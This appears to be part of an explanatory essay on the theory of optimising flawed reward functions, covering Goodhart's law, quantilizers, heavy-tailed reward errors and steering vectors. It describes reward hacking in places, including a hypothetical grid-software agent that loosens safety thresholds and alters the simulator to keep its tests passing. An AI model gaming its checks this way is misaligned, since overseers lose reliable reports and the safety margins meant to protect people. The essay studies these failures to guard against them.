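In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is the value an agent loses compared with the best it could have done. They proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed average error there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. With a million equally likely states, an average error of 0.00000001 would mean an error of at most 0.01 in any one state and a regret of at most 0.02, but few tests could establish an average that small.

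A less extreme average is enough if the AI keeps to behaviour similar to what people tested. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this kind. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the error under the tested behaviour. Let $C$ limit how far the AI's behaviour may depart from it, as measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, minus one. Among all policies within that limit, the one with the best score loses at most

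$$2\sigma\sqrt{C}$$

compared with the one that is truly best. In the example $\sigma$ is 0.01, so with $C = 1$ the loss is at most 0.02, and the AI can choose the flawed state only about once in a thousand tries. To choose it every time, the AI would need a $C$ of about a million. The bound would then be 20, which guarantees nothing when values run from 0 to 1.

### Goods that the target leaves out

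Choosing the overrated state is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975 about monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. A relationship that holds in ordinary cases may not hold in extreme ones. Raising a measure does not help if it is correlated with what people want but does not cause it. And other people or systems may learn to manipulate the measure.

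*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the developers would. Early in training, outputs with high scores still tend to be good, but further optimisation favours outputs that score well for superficial reasons.

Competition for resources can produce this pattern even when the goal has no error in what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, generalised the example of health and freedom. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's goal includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources and has a minimum. They proved that if the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that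 attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute its goal includes.

The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. None of them can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each and is worth 20. Suppose the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and wellbeing, which is worth 18. If its goal mentions only revenue and engagement, it can pass through the best state, and someone who checked at that point would have seen only improvement. But it then continues to about 7 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which is worth about 14.

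Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition is too weak to show that the loss will happen, because the attributes may have minimums that aren't very low. Neth also objects that it is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, and a goal can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

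Neth proposes a simpler condition: some feature the target omits is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it reaches that minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, optimisation that converges will leave people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, and the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of it and no beauty. True value falls by 1.75 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises by 0.25 if it started with 2 of each, because that world had less to lose.

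As remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered making the robot leave attributes the goal doesn't mention as they are, and continually updating the goal to mention whatever matters most at the moment. Under their assumptions, combining the two reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that both need people to measure the things that were too hard to put into the goal. Neth suggests stopping when things start getting worse instead, but this works only if people notice in time and the AI lets them switch it off.

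### Choosing from the top few per cent

A milder optimiser avoids some of these failures without a better goal. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by how well they score on its goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the best-scoring 1%.

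No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. So for any harm $c(a) \ge 0$ that an action might do,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

and this holds however wrong the goal is. If the base distribution makes each of the million states equally likely, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses the flawed one at most once in 10,000 tries. On average its choices are worth about 0.995, nearly as much as the best state. As $q$ shrinks to one in a million, it turns into an ordinary maximiser and takes the flawed state.

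How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. If people do something harmful 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ might do it every time. Harms that depend on a series of choices are harder to limit because each choice multiplies the limit by 100, so it is 10,000 times the original risk after two choices and a million times after three. A quantilizer also rarely finds plans that people would almost never think of, and finding such plans is a large part of what anyone would want from a very capable AI.

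### Errors that are rare but enormous

Reducing $q$ makes a quantilizer optimize harder. Several theorems cover the limit as $q$ approaches zero. They treat the score as true value plus an error, and describe how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a flawed target depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless, and strong when it does harm. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as with financial returns. When the error has a much heavier tail than value does, and the two are independent, a very high score is almost certainly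 due to a very large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined the usual safeguard in training chatbots, which is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A model that learns to produce errors above 1,000 once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it produces errors above a million once in a million answers, it gains as much with a divergence below 0.00003. In both cases, its other answers are no better than before. If the probability of an error above $x$ were instead $e^{-x}$, either change would require a divergence of about 1.

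Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit. They also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and an automated search for sequences with extreme scores found only small gains. These results suggest that the errors in those two models are light-tailed.

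Independence is harder to defend. Earlier experiments had found that optimising a reward model too far makes answers worse, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light tails in which the error averages zero at every level of value. Value follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except where value lies between −1 and 1. There, the error has a variance of 4. A score of 10 could come from a true value of 10, but it is vastly more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error. However hard the AI searches, it will nearly always pick options worth at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because an option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error than one worth 0.)

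Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out two cases in which value and error depend on each other. In one, both are normal, with variances $a$ for value and $b$ for the error, and covariance $c$. Options that score above a high threshold $m$ have an average true value of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

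With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0$, value rises by 0.8 units for each extra unit of score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*, because value keeps rising even though score and value become nearly uncorrelated among the selected options.

Their result requires value to vary more than the error. Otherwise, optimisation can be harmful even with light tails. If $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, errors tend to be largest where value is lowest, and the coefficient is −0.25, so harder optimisation makes the outcome steadily worse.

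In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors again tend to accompany the lowest values. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average value of the selected options falls toward zero, its minimum, in proportion to $1/m^{k-1}$, where a larger $k$ means a lighter tail. A lighter tail is therefore not always safer, since at a threshold of 10 this factor is 0.01 for $k = 3$ but 0.001 for $k = 4$.

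In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from such results that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error or know in advance when optimisation will turn harmful. This is a good argument for caution. They also consider harmful optimisation a plausible default, but that claim depends on the error having a heavier tail than value. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested provide no evidence that it does.

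### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider goals that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In one example, an AI maintains the software for a power grid, and its goal is to have few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. By contrast, an AI that acted at random would be unlikely to get a change accepted.

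They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worth less than a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can be no higher than the value of behaving with no knowledge of the world. Let $\epsilon$ be roughly what an agent achieves by expertly maximising an arbitrary goal, and let $p$ be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. A safe goal must then contain at least

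$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \epsilon\big)$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, which come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\epsilon$. It reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by $p$ allows for alternatives, because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible.

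With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the bound is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. Specifying one outcome for the software agent might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so an agent that learns one famine is bad learns nothing about the next. In reality these values are related, which is why learned representations are useful. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes form groups of equal value, and argue that the information required would remain enormous. But they still treat the groups as independent of one another, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. The result therefore explains how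 a goal could require too much information, but doesn't show that a goal built on learned concepts does.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However small the amount of information, some goal containing only that much does better than ignorance when optimised to some limited extent, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are truly better than others. One can't work out from the law when to stop optimising.

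### How hard to push a steering vector

Steering a language model has its own version of this problem. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models*, studied what happens as the added vector gets longer. They measured alignment as the probability of a desired answer minus that of an undesired one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If it starts at $B_0$, then after a push of size $r$ it is at least

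$$\tanh\left(k r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right)$$

where $k$ depends on the model and on how well the vector separates good answers from bad. This curve is nearly straight at first, unless $B_0$ is close to −1, and levels off near 1. Helpfulness, the probability of answering a question correctly, has an upper limit that falls with $r^2$ for small pushes. With very large ones, the model ends up guessing.

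Doubling a small push roughly doubles the gain in alignment and quadruples the loss of helpfulness. Suppose a push of size $r$ raises alignment by $10r$ points and lowers helpfulness by $r^2$ points, and a developer weights the two equally. The best push is then 5, for a net gain of 25 points. A push of 10 has no net benefit, because it raises alignment by 100 points and lowers helpfulness by 100.

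Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. They steered the chat model toward racist and harmful answers, and the base model toward refusing harmful requests. Behaviour followed the predicted curve in each case, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell as the steering vectors got longer.

The theorem on alignment assumes that the push separates good answers from bad ones, so it doesn't cover a vector that points at the wrong concept. If the vector is only tilted from the right direction by an angle $\theta$, a rough estimate is that a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the push helps. The developer must then push $1/\cos\theta$ times as hard for the same benefit, which multiplies the loss of helpfulness by $1/\cos^2\theta$. A 10-degree error increases that loss by about 3%, and a 60-degree error quadruples it.

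### Which assumptions real value directions meet

No experiment has shown that the error of a value direction stays below some small $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Most tests, such as ranking situations by pleasantness, don't measure the size of the error.

The favourable geometry of the ball is also unproven. CLIP scales its vectors to length one, which limits every score and so rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. But the simulated robot could produce only a few of the images that such vectors might represent, and nobody has shown that the vectors for those images fill anything like a ball. Curvature is even harder to establish, because one must find the best outcome before measuring how sharply value falls away from it.

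Real value directions probably do leave things out, which is the assumption that leads to damage. A single axis would omit most of each moral direction that Reblitz-Richardson measured. Whether the omissions matter depends on the system. A chatbot rarely has to take resources from anything else to give a kinder answer, but an agent that runs a hospital or a power grid diverts resources all the time.

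The easiest assumption for engineers to guarantee is that the AI stays close to ordinary behaviour. Prasad and colleagues had Gemma write 256 possible corrections and used a probe to choose the best, so no correction could become more than 256 times as likely as it was without the probe. A quantilizer with $q = 1/256$ gives the same guarantee, which holds however wrong the probe is. Training a model on the probe's scores gives no such guarantee unless something else limits how far the model can change.
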